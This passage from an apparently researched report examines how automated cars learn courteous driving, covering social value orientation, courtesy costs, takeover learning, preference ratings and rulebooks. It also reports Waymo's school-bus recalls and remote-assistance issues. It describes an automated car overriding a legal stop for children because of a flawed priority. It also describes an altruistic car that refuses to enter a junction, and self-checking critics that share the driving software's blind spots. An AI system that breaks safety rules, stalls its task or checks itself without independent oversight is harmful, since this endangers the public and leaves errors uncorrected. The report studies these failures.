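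Some researchers have therefore widened the second term. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), drivers weigh their own delay against the extra delay they cause to traffic as a whole. *Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) applies the SVO formula to an automated car's following distance and speed, balancing its energy use against the smoothness of the traffic behind it. In simulations, moving from the selfish setting to the collective one raised the average speed of the affected traffic by at least 38%. Counting everyone is fairer to the drivers queuing behind the car, but it can also justify never letting anyone out of a side road, because there is often a queue that would be delayed.

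### Predicting generosity and being generous

The best-known use of SVO in driving is mainly to predict what other drivers will do. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) studied 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic on US Highway 101, recorded by cameras for the public NGSIM dataset. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what drivers value, such as progress and comfort, and then estimated each driver's SVO angle from how the car moved.

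Their software predicts the path a nearby driver would take at each of several angles and compares these paths with what the driver actually does. It uses the best-fitting angle as its estimate, which it keeps updating. Since each driver's best plan depends on what the others do, the software models the merge as a game and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own.

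Schwarting and colleagues report a 25% reduction in prediction error compared with a simple model that treats other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers cut the error by 5%. Giving each driver a fixed SVO angle brought the reduction to 18%, and updating the angle during the merge brought it to 25%, so most of the improvement came from SVO.

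It is less clear that the angle measures a driver's character. In one of the recorded merges, the driver in the through lane looked egoistic at first and left no room. A few seconds later he dropped back and looked prosocial, and once the other car had merged he closed the gap and looked egoistic again. He may have changed his mind, or he may have only just noticed the other car. The angle usefully summarizes what a driver is doing, but one merge is weak evidence of how much he cares about other people.

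A car can predict other drivers' generosity accurately without being generous itself. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, Schwarting and colleagues' automated car let two egoistic drivers pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down for it. A completely selfish car would benefit from the same predictions. *SocialTraj* (2025) also uses social value orientation (SVO) to predict other drivers' paths.

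The car's own angle is set separately in the software. Schwarting and colleagues say that a prosocial angle may be desirable, but that the car could also become more competitive when it merges, as people do. In the highway recordings, merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others. A car that matched them would be more predictable, and so more socially compliant in the researchers' sense, but less considerate.

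### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, dealt directly with the car's own conduct. They worried that as cars got better at predicting people, they would learn to cut in, because they could count on others to brake. Their remedy was to add a courtesy term to the costs that the car tries to keep low:

C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_human − C_alternative)

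C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_human is the cost to the other driver if the car carries out its plan, and C_alternative is what that driver's cost would have been in a better case. The car's total cost is C_self plus λ times the amount by which C_human exceeds C_alternative. This added penalty is zero if the other driver is no worse off than in the alternative, and the car gets no credit for making that driver better off.

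Whether the car yields depends heavily on the alternative its behavior is compared with. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as it was. They simulated a person turning right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. Under the first two alternatives, the person could have turned at once, so the courteous car slowed down to let them go. Under the third, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the car went first and incurred no penalty.

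At the roadworks, too, the car's decision depends on the alternative its action is compared with. If the alternative is a fully helpful car, closing the gap adds 5 seconds to the merging driver's wait and incurs a penalty of 5λ. Giving way delays the car by 2 seconds, so it gives way when λ is more than 0.4, which is the value of tan φ at about 22°. If the alternative is that the car carries on closing the gap, there is no penalty for any value of λ. Choosing the alternative therefore means deciding what drivers owe one another, which the recordings don't show.

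In the other simulations, a higher λ made the car leave more room when it changed lanes in front of a person, so the person braked less. When the person was driving faster, the courteous car moved in behind them instead. It also waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned immediately and forced the driver to brake.

In another simulation, the automated car had to use the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction while a human driver approached from the other direction. The very courteous version backed up to block a third car behind it from getting in that driver's way. The courtesy term ignored the third car, which had no human driver in the simulation. If the third car had carried people, the automated car would have been rude to them in order to be polite to the oncoming driver. Sun and colleagues accept that the problem of being courteous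 to many people at once is unsolved.

They also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They took 153 lane changes from recordings of Interstate 80 in California and used inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of them, once with the courtesy term and once without. An extra term nearly always improves the fit to the training examples, so the fair test was on the other 53. In those, paths planned with the courtesy term were significantly closer to the human paths and left more room for the driver behind.

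This is good evidence that drivers avoid making others brake, but weaker evidence of their motives, because a driver who worries about being hit from behind also leaves more room. The selfish model penalized being close to other cars but did not account for how hard the driver behind would have to brake. Sun and colleagues warn that inverse reinforcement learning may produce a good model of human drivers without showing what a car should aim for. They suggest that designers could set λ higher than people do, particularly when the car has no passengers.

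Chang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Driver Character*, turned a similar idea into an automatic label for courtesy. They measured the courtesy of driver B's path y towards driver A as

ψ(y) = E[r_A | x, y] − E[r_A | x]

Here x is the scene so far and r_A is A's reward. The first term is the reward A can expect if B takes this path, and the second is the reward A could expect before knowing what B will do. If A is merging and could expect to lose 4 seconds, and B's path cuts this to 1, B's courtesy is 3 seconds. Networks trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset made both predictions, so nobody had to watch and judge the clips. The researchers then trained a simulated driver with adjustable courtesy, so that developers can test a car among both rude and polite drivers.

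A developer could also use such labels to pick out courteous demonstrations, which would reduce the work of judging merges by hand. But the measure compares drivers with what is normal in the data, so in a city where hardly anyone lets others in, a driver who grudgingly left a small gap would score as courteous. Someone also has to choose the reward r_A. Chang and colleagues measured courtesy only between vehicles, so the score didn't include effects on the pedestrians and cyclists in the scene.

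### When the drivers disagree

Real recordings mix patient drivers with pushy ones, and a single reward fitted to all of them may describe none of them. Koev's thesis tries to learn the skill of driving from everyone while leaving the designer to choose the attitude. It builds on IQ-Learn, a method that recovers a reward without repeatedly retraining a policy for each new guess. Koev adds a penalty for departing from a target:

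E[(r − λR)²], where R = cos α × r_own + sin α × r_social

In this formula, r is the reward the method infers, and R is the target. r_own covers the car's progress, speed and collisions. r_social is positive when the car slows down to let approaching vehicles through and negative when it makes them brake. The designer sets the angle α, and λ now sets the scale of the target, so setting λ to zero removes any social guidance from the inferred reward.

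Koev trained the system on equal numbers of egoistic, prosocial and altruistic demonstrations, all produced by other computer policies. He tested it at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The last row of the table shows the same method with no target.

| Target | Collided | Reached destination | Ran out of time | Time spent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic (0°) | 29% | 55% | 16% | 21% |
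| Prosocial (45°) | 23% | 46% | 32% | 33% |
| Altruistic (90°) | 11% | 1% | 88% | 71% |
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

The angle clearly changed how the car behaved, even though the demonstrations were the same each time. The altruistic car disrupted crossing traffic least because it hardly ever entered the junction. This follows from the formula, which gives the car's own progress no weight at 90°, but such a car would be no help to a passenger or to anyone stuck behind it.

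None of these cars drove well. Even the prosocial one crashed in nearly a quarter of its attempts, as did the prosocial policy that supplied a third of the demonstrations. The experiment therefore tests the steering mechanism rather than a usable car. Koev also acknowledges that real traffic data lack labels for drivers' intentions, so the method still needs to be tested on human driving.

More importantly, the car did not learn its concern for others from the demonstrations, because Koev wrote r_social by hand and chose the angle. A regulator can inspect a stated angle and check the car's behaviour against it, which is hard to do with a preference encoded in a network. But a company can also sell an egoistic setting as a sporty driving mode, which puts people outside the car at greater risk. r_social also counts only vehicles, and Koev notes that a car that stops for every other car may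 still be in the way of a pedestrian waiting to cross.

### A learned reward on public roads

These tests of SVO and the courtesy term all used recordings or simulations. Inverse reinforcement learning itself has been used on public roads, in a planner from the self-driving developer Motional described in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The planner's search program tries out sequences of accelerating and braking and proposes up to 100 safe-looking paths. A network trained on 1,360 hours of expert human driving then scores the paths, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

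On public roads in Las Vegas, the car drove 268 miles under this system, and the safety driver took over for safety reasons about once every 18 miles. With the search program alone, the safety driver took over about once every 8 miles, and the ride was less comfortable. These are small samples, and takeovers depend on how nervous the safety driver is. But none of the takeovers with the full system happened because a car cut in or because the self-driving car followed the vehicle ahead too closely.

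TreeIRL tested inverse reinforcement learning on the road, but it didn't test whether a car can learn to value other people's interests. Training raises the score of whichever proposed path is closest to what the human driver did. This is very similar to behaviour cloning with a list of options, and the "reward" it learns measures how closely a path resembles human driving. The search program's handwritten reward covers comfort, speed, collisions and clearance, but not delays to other drivers. The tests covered only following a lane and controlling speed. The car may have picked up some good manners, such as gradual braking, from its demonstrators, but Tomov and colleagues didn't measure whether it let other drivers in.

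### Will people take advantage of a considerate car?

If a car always gives way, other people may learn to go first every time. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises Millard-Ball's game-theory argument that taking the gap is then other people's best choice. It also cites a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated vehicle. The experimenters thought people were exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving, but some may instead have trusted it to behave predictably.

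If the SVO formula treats each merge separately, it can't prevent this. At the roadworks, a car set to 45° lets in the first driver because doing so saves that driver 5 seconds and delays the car by only 2. The same reasoning applies to each driver after that, so after ten drivers the car has waited 20 seconds. If the formula also counted the delay to two cars behind, the car wouldn't let in even the first driver, which seems too harsh. Taking turns is a better rule here, but it requires the car to remember that it has just let someone in.

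Others have proposed that the car should punish people who bully it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which people bullied a self-driving car out of its right of way in a simple driving task, but did so significantly less often after the car adapted its driving to punish them. On a real road, such punishment could easily delay or endanger people who had done nothing wrong, and the study leaves open how it would work alongside a car's safety features.

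Pedestrians make the problem harder because they have more to lose in a collision. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle. Each player gained points for crossing first and lost points for changing speed. If they collided, the vehicle lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150.

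In the smoothest of the 3,456 rounds, the two players' SVO angles soon added up to about 90°, meaning one player claimed priority and the other gave way. Both raced ahead when the sum was lower, and both held back and wasted time when it was higher. The most considerate angle for a car therefore depends on the other person. For example, if a pedestrian stops and waves the car on, a car that keeps waiting delays them both.

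Yang and colleagues argue that neither demonstrations nor optimised rewards are enough to reveal such norms. They compared successful rounds with unsuccessful ones and gave an AI player the principles that distinguished the two. Playing live against people, it scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people did. The principles came from human behaviour, but the researchers first decided which outcomes counted as good.

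One of the norms they found is a poor guide to considerate driving. When neither player had an advantage in position or speed, the vehicle still went first more often, which the researchers link to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. A car that learned this norm would coordinate smoothly with pedestrians by relying on their fear of being hit, which conflicts with the Highway Code's advice to take extra care around vulnerable people.

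Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, suggest using such fears in a limited way. They argue that a car that always yields to pedestrians can end up making no progress. Their model lets the car credibly threaten either a very small risk of collision or a larger chance of coming uncomfortably close. They tried this with a real automated vehicle and volunteers under controlled safety conditions. The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour well, and on that basis they appeared to be protecting their personal space as well as avoiding a crash.

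This may be acceptable towards an adult who is standing on the kerb without priority, where the threat is only that the car will keep a steady speed. It is much harder to justify towards a wheelchair user who is halfway across and can't step back. A pedestrian who walks out at a crossing where the law gives her priority isn't exploiting the car, even if she does it every morning. Before it makes such a threat, a car needs to know who is in front of it and who has priority, and the SVO formula includes neither.

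## Can people correct a car's conduct by taking over, rating its driving or writing rules?

People who instruct a car can correct it in situations that no demonstrator encountered, or favor more generous merges than most drivers would make. But the instruction has to be right, and the car has to apply it in the right situations.

### Correcting the car where it goes wrong

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy for small errors that build up. Developers first clone a policy from human driving and then repeat four steps:

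1. The policy drives, and the software logs the situations it gets into.
2. An expert labels each situation with the action a good driver would take.
3. The developers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data.
4. They retrain the policy on the whole collection and let it drive again.

If the cloned car brakes late at the roadworks and the merging driver stops halfway across, that scene is added to the training data after one round with the label "wait". After several rounds, the data include many of the odd positions this policy tends to get into.

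This is why the extra cost is at most uεT, rather than εT² as with plain cloning. Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, so it already includes mistakes that follow earlier ones. A drive of T steps therefore contains εT disagreements with the expert on average, and each adds at most u to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, and doubling the length of the drive doubles this limit.

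The bound doesn't guarantee a small ε. If the network's input doesn't show indicators, the expert's labels will appear inconsistent, and more rounds won't help much. u can also be large, because one wrong action can cause a collision, which can't be undone. If u is 100, the bound goes back up to 10, the same as for plain cloning.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in a kart-racing video game. After about 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off the track, whereas a policy cloned from recordings barely improved with more recorded laps. Real cars are harder to train this way because a half-trained policy has to drive among real people. It is also hard for people to label the right steering angle while the car does something else, because they steer by making small corrections and feeling the result.

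### Learning from takeovers

Developers can avoid both problems by letting a person take control whenever the car seems about to go wrong. One version, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), adds only what the person does during these takeovers to the training data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, also used the action that the person rejected. When someone takes over, the software records what the person did and what the policy was about to do. Training pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the rejected action towards −1. These values replace a hand-written reward.

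Training also passes the values back to earlier actions. Each action takes on γ times the value of the one after it, where γ is slightly less than 1. (This leaves out a small term that keeps the policy trying different actions.) If γ is 0.99, a value of −1 becomes about −0.90 ten steps earlier. At ten decisions a second, training can therefore also discourage what the car did a second before the person stepped in.

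The researchers tested this in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where a person supervised using a racing wheel. They trained the policies in 20 scenarios and tested them in 10 others. The takeover methods in the table each had 50,000 steps of driving in total, while the method without a person had a million.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Collisions in training | Reached destination in tests |
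|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50,000 | – | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 56 | 30% |
| Takeovers given extra weight | 37,100 | 49 | 70% |
| Earlier +1/−1 method | 15,700 | 34 | 80% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | None | 7,440 | 77% |

Marking the rejected action evidently used the person's time much better than HG-DAgger did. The three-point lead over the earlier method means little, because results varied by about that much between runs. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, supervision mainly made training safer, preventing thousands of simulated crashes. The finished policy still had 0.31 collisions per test drive, but the scenarios were hard, and the human demonstrations averaged 0.39.

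Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Its first actions were almost random. The training took 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is nearly three hours, although the researchers reported about two. Takeovers became less frequent, increased when the vehicle met busier scenes, and then decreased again. By 80,000 steps it could complete its training route without help, and it also drove a second route that it hadn't practised.

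On the first route, the vehicle slowed and stopped for a pedestrian who was crossing. The policy's only information about its surroundings was a list of 240 distances to nearby vehicles and obstacles. It could learn to stop for whatever was in its way, but it could not learn to treat people more considerately than objects, for example by giving an elderly pedestrian more time.

### What a takeover leaves out

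A takeover shows that something was wrong, but not what it was. Suppose a test driver brakes at the roadworks just as the car is about to close the gap. She may have expected a collision, thought the car was being rude, or noticed a child further along the pavement. In each case the software records only that she braked and the car would have accelerated. If the perception system missed the other car's indicator, penalising the policy for accelerating would not fix that fault, and could make the car timid whenever another car is alongside. Asking the driver to record her reason would help, if she does it while she still remembers.

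The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. Test drivers are mainly there to prevent crashes, so they may see no reason to take over when a car moving at walking pace blocks ten drivers from merging. If developers treat everything the test driver left alone as acceptable, the car learns that blocking merging drivers is acceptable.

The person can also be wrong. The same research group, in Li, Wang and colleagues' *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), points out that supervisors may be too cautious, for example by staying behind a slow vehicle when it would be better to overtake. They also give an upper bound on the expected failures while the policy and the person share control. Apart from a further term that shrinks quickly when the supervisor is careful, the bound is

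(p + q) / (1 − γ)

Here p is the probability that the expert's own action is unsafe, and q is the probability that the expert fails to step in when the car's action is unsafe. If both are 0.001 and γ is 0.99, this comes to 0.2. If the expert gets bored and q rises to 0.005, it comes to 0.6. A better learning algorithm doesn't remove either term, so the guarantee depends on the expert's judgement and attention.

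### Asking people which path is better

Raters don't have to drive, or react in time. They look at two possible paths through the same scene and say which is better, and the developers fit a reward, R, that accounts for their choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A is preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as A's reward pulls ahead of B's. Training adjusts a reward network to minimise

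L = −Σ log P(the preferred path is preferred to the other)

where the sum covers all the rated pairs. The network can then score paths that nobody has rated. Developers train the driving policy to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the policy they started with, much like the penalty in spiced self-play.

The formula has the same form as the one for inverse reinforcement learning, but it uses raters' choices instead of drivers'. Leaving a gap delays a driver by a few seconds but doesn't delay a rater who approves of it. If 20% of drivers leave a gap but 80% of raters prefer one, a reward fitted to the driving favours closing the gap, and a reward fitted to the ratings favours leaving it. Ratings therefore come closer to what people think drivers should do, which is the standard that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recommend.

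In 2025 Waymo released WOD-E2E, a dataset for end-to-end driving with 4,021 clips (about 12 hours) of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. For the clips used in testing, human raters scored several possible paths from 0 to 10. A driving model does well if its path is close to one the raters scored highly, whether or not the human driver took it. Two quite different paths can therefore both get good marks, which a comparison with one recording doesn't allow. The test is still open-loop, so a driver the car cuts off can't react.

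Luke Rowe and colleagues also used the ratings for training. Their model, Poutine, first learned to imitate 94 hours of driving. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 rated scenes, with more reward for paths that the raters liked. It won Waymo's 2025 challenge with an average score of 7.99 out of 10. On another set of clips, the version trained only by imitation had scored 8.12, almost as high as the paths the human drivers took. The raters evidently did not consider the human drivers perfect, so ratings can contain information that the recordings lack.

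Preference training doesn't always require people to compare paths. In 2025 Ran Tian and Kratarth Goel described a cheaper method for models that simulate traffic. It ranks a model's own paths by how closely they match recorded driving, and treats the closer ones as preferred. This made the simulated traffic more realistic, but the preferred paths can also reproduce drivers' bad habits.

### Do raters reward consideration or comfort?

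In most merges, comfort and consideration favour the same path, since slowing down early is pleasant for the passenger and helps the driver moving in. They conflict when the car would have to brake firmly to leave a gap but could close it smoothly. A rater watching from the car's own cameras will notice hard braking but may give little thought to a driver left stranded in the closing lane. If the data contain few such cases, the reward network may learn to reward smoothness rather than consideration, and the car will then smoothly close gaps that other drivers need.

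Raters also have their own views about manners. Most drivers in the Dick Lovett survey thought it rude to merge at the last moment, and raters who agree might well approve of a car that refused to let a late-merging driver in.

Developers can't tell from an overall score whether a rater gave a five for rudeness or for harsh braking. They could ask for separate scores for safety, comfort and courtesy, and show raters the same merge from the other driver's seat. They could also collect pairs of paths in which the smoother one is ruder. Without such pairs, more ratings would make the overall score more precise but wouldn't separate courtesy from comfort.

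### Ranking the rules

Engineers can also write rules for how a car should drive. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a systematic way to do this, called a rulebook. It ranks the rules by priority, and each rule gives a path a violation score, which is zero if the path follows the rule and higher the more it departs from it. To compare two paths, the software finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and chooses the path that violates it less, even if that path does worse on lower-ranked rules.

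Ranking rules differs from adding up weighted penalties. Suppose a car is stuck behind a delivery lorry on a road with solid double lines. If crossing the lines adds 30 penalty points and each second of delay adds one, the car waits if it expects a delay of under 30 seconds and crosses if it expects a longer one. A rulebook that ranks the lines above delay keeps the car waiting until the lorry leaves, while one that ranks delay above the lines makes the car cross even to save one second.

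A strict ranking suits safety, because no amount of saved time should justify hitting somebody. It works badly where sensible drivers trade one consideration against another, as the experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues did with the slow cyclist. Engineers can write such trade-offs into the rules, but they have to anticipate each exception. For example, a rule might not count crossing the lines as a violation if the vehicle ahead has been stationary for 20 seconds and the other lane is clear.

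How each rule is scored also matters. If the top rule is to stay as far as possible from cyclists, two paths will almost never tie on it, and the car will accept any delay for an extra centimetre. The score has to stop rising beyond some distance, such as 1.5 metres, for the lower rules to have much effect.

Censi and colleagues allow some pairs of rules to stay unranked. A developer could rank safety above courtesy everywhere but leave courtesy and comfort unranked. A city could then rank those two without reversing the developer's ranking.

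*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou et al., 2021) compared a handwritten rulebook with people's opinions. Annotators chose between different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenarios, and the researchers scored each path on 14 rules. Fairly simple models trained on the annotators' choices could predict those choices accurately from the scores alone. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate than the models but easier to understand, and the cases where it differed from the annotators helped show which rules to change or add. This is a good use of ratings because an engineer can see which rule or priority caused a disagreement and decide whether the rulebook or the crowd was right.

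### Telling the car in words

Systems built on language models can take instructions in ordinary language. Talk2Drive, a system that Can Cui and colleagues built and tested on a real car, turns spoken requests into driving commands. It can act on a direct request to drive faster or on a remark that the passenger is in a hurry. A memory of each person's preferences cut takeovers by up to 65% compared with the same system without it. The person being driven made the takeovers, though, so they measure that person's satisfaction. A passenger in a hurry is partly asking the car to delay other people, who can't give it instructions.

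Another system, LLaDA, uses a language model to adapt the car's plans to the rules in the local driver's handbook, so engineers don't have to code every local difference by hand. But when the handbook gives general advice, such as the Highway Code's advice to be considerate, the model still has to infer what that means for a learner driver who has stalled beside some cones.

Some instructions come from people outside the car, such as a police officer directing traffic around a collision. Waymo uses models that combine images and language to interpret these scenes, where the meaning of a gesture depends on what else is happening. This is difficult even for a leading developer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand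 signals.

### Waymo's backstop and its Critic

Waymo also uses rules in the separate layer that checks its cars' planned paths. According to Waymo's August 2026 account, the layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is itself based on AI, using reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is more than a list of handwritten rules.

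Physical limits are easier to check than traffic law, which depends more on interpretation. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 15 metres, so a plan to stop in ten metres is impossible whatever the driving policy has learned. To enforce the rule about stopped school buses, however, the layer needs a description of the scene that identifies the yellow vehicle ahead as a school bus and its red lights as flashing. If that description is wrong, the layer can approve an illegal path.

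A backstop of this kind also does little to make the car courteous. It would not stop the car from closing the gap at the roadworks at walking pace.

Waymo's Critic, an AI system with a broader job, looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles the cars cover each week, and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. Human raters could not review that much driving. Waymo's examples of what the Critic checks are safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress through a turn and comfortable braking. Waymo calls this a range of behaviours, so the Critic may well check courtesy too, but most of the examples beyond safety and law concern the passenger.

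Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driving software risks evaluating itself. The Critic reduces that risk only if its mistakes differ from the driving software's, but both rely on the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets a gesture, the car may respond wrongly and the Critic may fail to detect the error. Checks by people and complaints from those outside the car remain useful because they can catch errors the model misses.

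### The school-bus test

Stopping for a school bus ought to be one of the easiest kinds of considerate conduct to teach by rule, because the rule doesn't rely on anyone's idea of good manners. Every American state requires drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as CBS News notes in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The rule protects children who may run across the road.

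In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule about stopping for school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, recorded in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after an incident in Atlanta. According to School Bus Fleet, a driverless car there went around the front of a bus as children were getting off. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

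Waymo traced many of these incidents to a conflict between two kinds of consideration, stopping for a school bus and staying out of its way. The company explained the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its software includes features that keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on.

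In a rulebook, this would be a mistake in priorities. Suppose the rules are to stay stopped for flashing red lights and not to impede a bus. If the stopping rule ranks higher, the car stays stopped even when it wrongly predicts that it is in the way, whereas with the opposite ranking a small prediction error is enough to send it past children. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped. The features existed before the September release without causing this behaviour, so the wrong priority could have gone unnoticed as long as the predictions were right.

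Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and then recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated by the time it filed the report. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, issued between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. In Waymo's account, its cars passed stopped school buses because a deliberate feature acted on a faulty prediction, so the cause was not imitation as such, although many human drivers pass stopped school buses too.

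The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo.

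The car's first response was correct, and the human instruction was wrong. Li and colleagues represent this risk with p, the chance that the expert gives an unsafe action. Copying the traffic around the car would have been no better. A rule that the car must stay stopped whenever it suspects a bus has its lights on would have prevented this violation, but it would also make the car wait needlessly behind some parked buses. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant answered as they did. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus.

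On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, neither of which has been determined yet.

The majority after the fix doesn't show that violations became more frequent, either, because the period after it was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first incident that Waymo linked to the fault and the end of the update, and almost a year passed between the end of the update and the query. If there had been ten incidents in those eight weeks and 20 in the next 35 weeks of school, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The real rates are not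 public because NHTSA treats the total counts as confidential, as Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The later incidents do show that the November update did not fully solve the problem.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behavior around school buses, had received no citations since March and would answer NHTSA's questions, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Eight months without a citation is encouraging and may mean that later corrections worked. But those months included the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it.

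Austin's school district had asked Waymo to take a simpler precaution and stop operating when students were usually being picked up and dropped off, as NHTSA noted in an email to the company. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But in 2026, when its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA.

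## Does limiting where and when a car drives make its conduct better?

Waymo could quickly bar its cars from freeways because a restriction doesn't require the cars to learn anything. For the same reason, they are no better at handling roadworks when the restriction ends, unless engineers have improved them in the meantime.

### Writing down the limits

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, and it comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also defines the levels of automation. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and features that the road or traffic must or must not have. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

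The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets out how to specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. It divides these conditions into scenery, such as road types, junctions and signs; the environment, such as rain, light and data connections; and moving elements, such as other road users and the vehicle itself. Each statement can include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in some circumstances. A developer might include mapped streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, exclude snow, and allow heavy rain only if the car stays below 25 mph.

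The boundaries have to be objective. "Light rain" is too vague, but a car can check a limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour against a sensor or a weather service. The need for objective boundaries makes social conditions hard to specify. A developer can keep a car away from roads with pedestrians, but maps and weather data don't show whether the driver in the next lane expects to be let in.

ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the conditions the car will meet where it is deployed, which are often wider. It accepts that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover everything that happens there. For example, "dry, mapped city streets in daylight" doesn't specify what the car should do when a lorry sheds its load or a police officer waves traffic onto the pavement.

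### Noticing the edge, and what happens next

To stay inside its ODD, a car must compare current conditions with the specification while it drives. ISO 34503 doesn't cover how, so each developer decides. Position, time and speed limit are easy to check. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a vehicle-testing standards body, proposes a computer-readable format in which every condition is measurable. The format is meant for simulation, but measurable limits are also easier to check on the road.

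Other limits depend on perception. A car that must not drive through roadworks has to recognise them, and if it misses the cones, it won't detect that it has left its ODD. Such limits are therefore least reliable in the situations the car recognises worst.

A brief change in the road need not count as leaving the conditions a system is limited to. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are worn for a short stretch, the system follows its map or the vehicle in front, and if they stay worn for longer, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over.

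That handover is the normal response at Level 3, where the person may have stopped watching the road. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after requesting the handover. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. In that time, someone who was reading has to look up and work out why the traffic is slowing. The driver may avoid a crash but fail to notice a motorcyclist trying to change lanes.

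A driverless car can get help from a remote assistant instead. Under SAE International's definition, the assistant supplies information or advice, and the car still does the driving. For example, an assistant might send a new path to a car that can't get past unannounced roadworks. Waymo's assistants often answer multiple-choice questions and never drive the car, according to a company statement quoted by The Autopian. Waymo said about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The typical one-way connection delay was 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so nearly all of the wait for an answer is the time a person takes to look at the scene and decide.

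Companies disclose little about how often their cars need this help. Markey (2026), a United States senator, found that firms differed in where their assistants worked, what qualifications they had and how much delay was acceptable. He called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on these assistants and asked the federal regulator to investigate.

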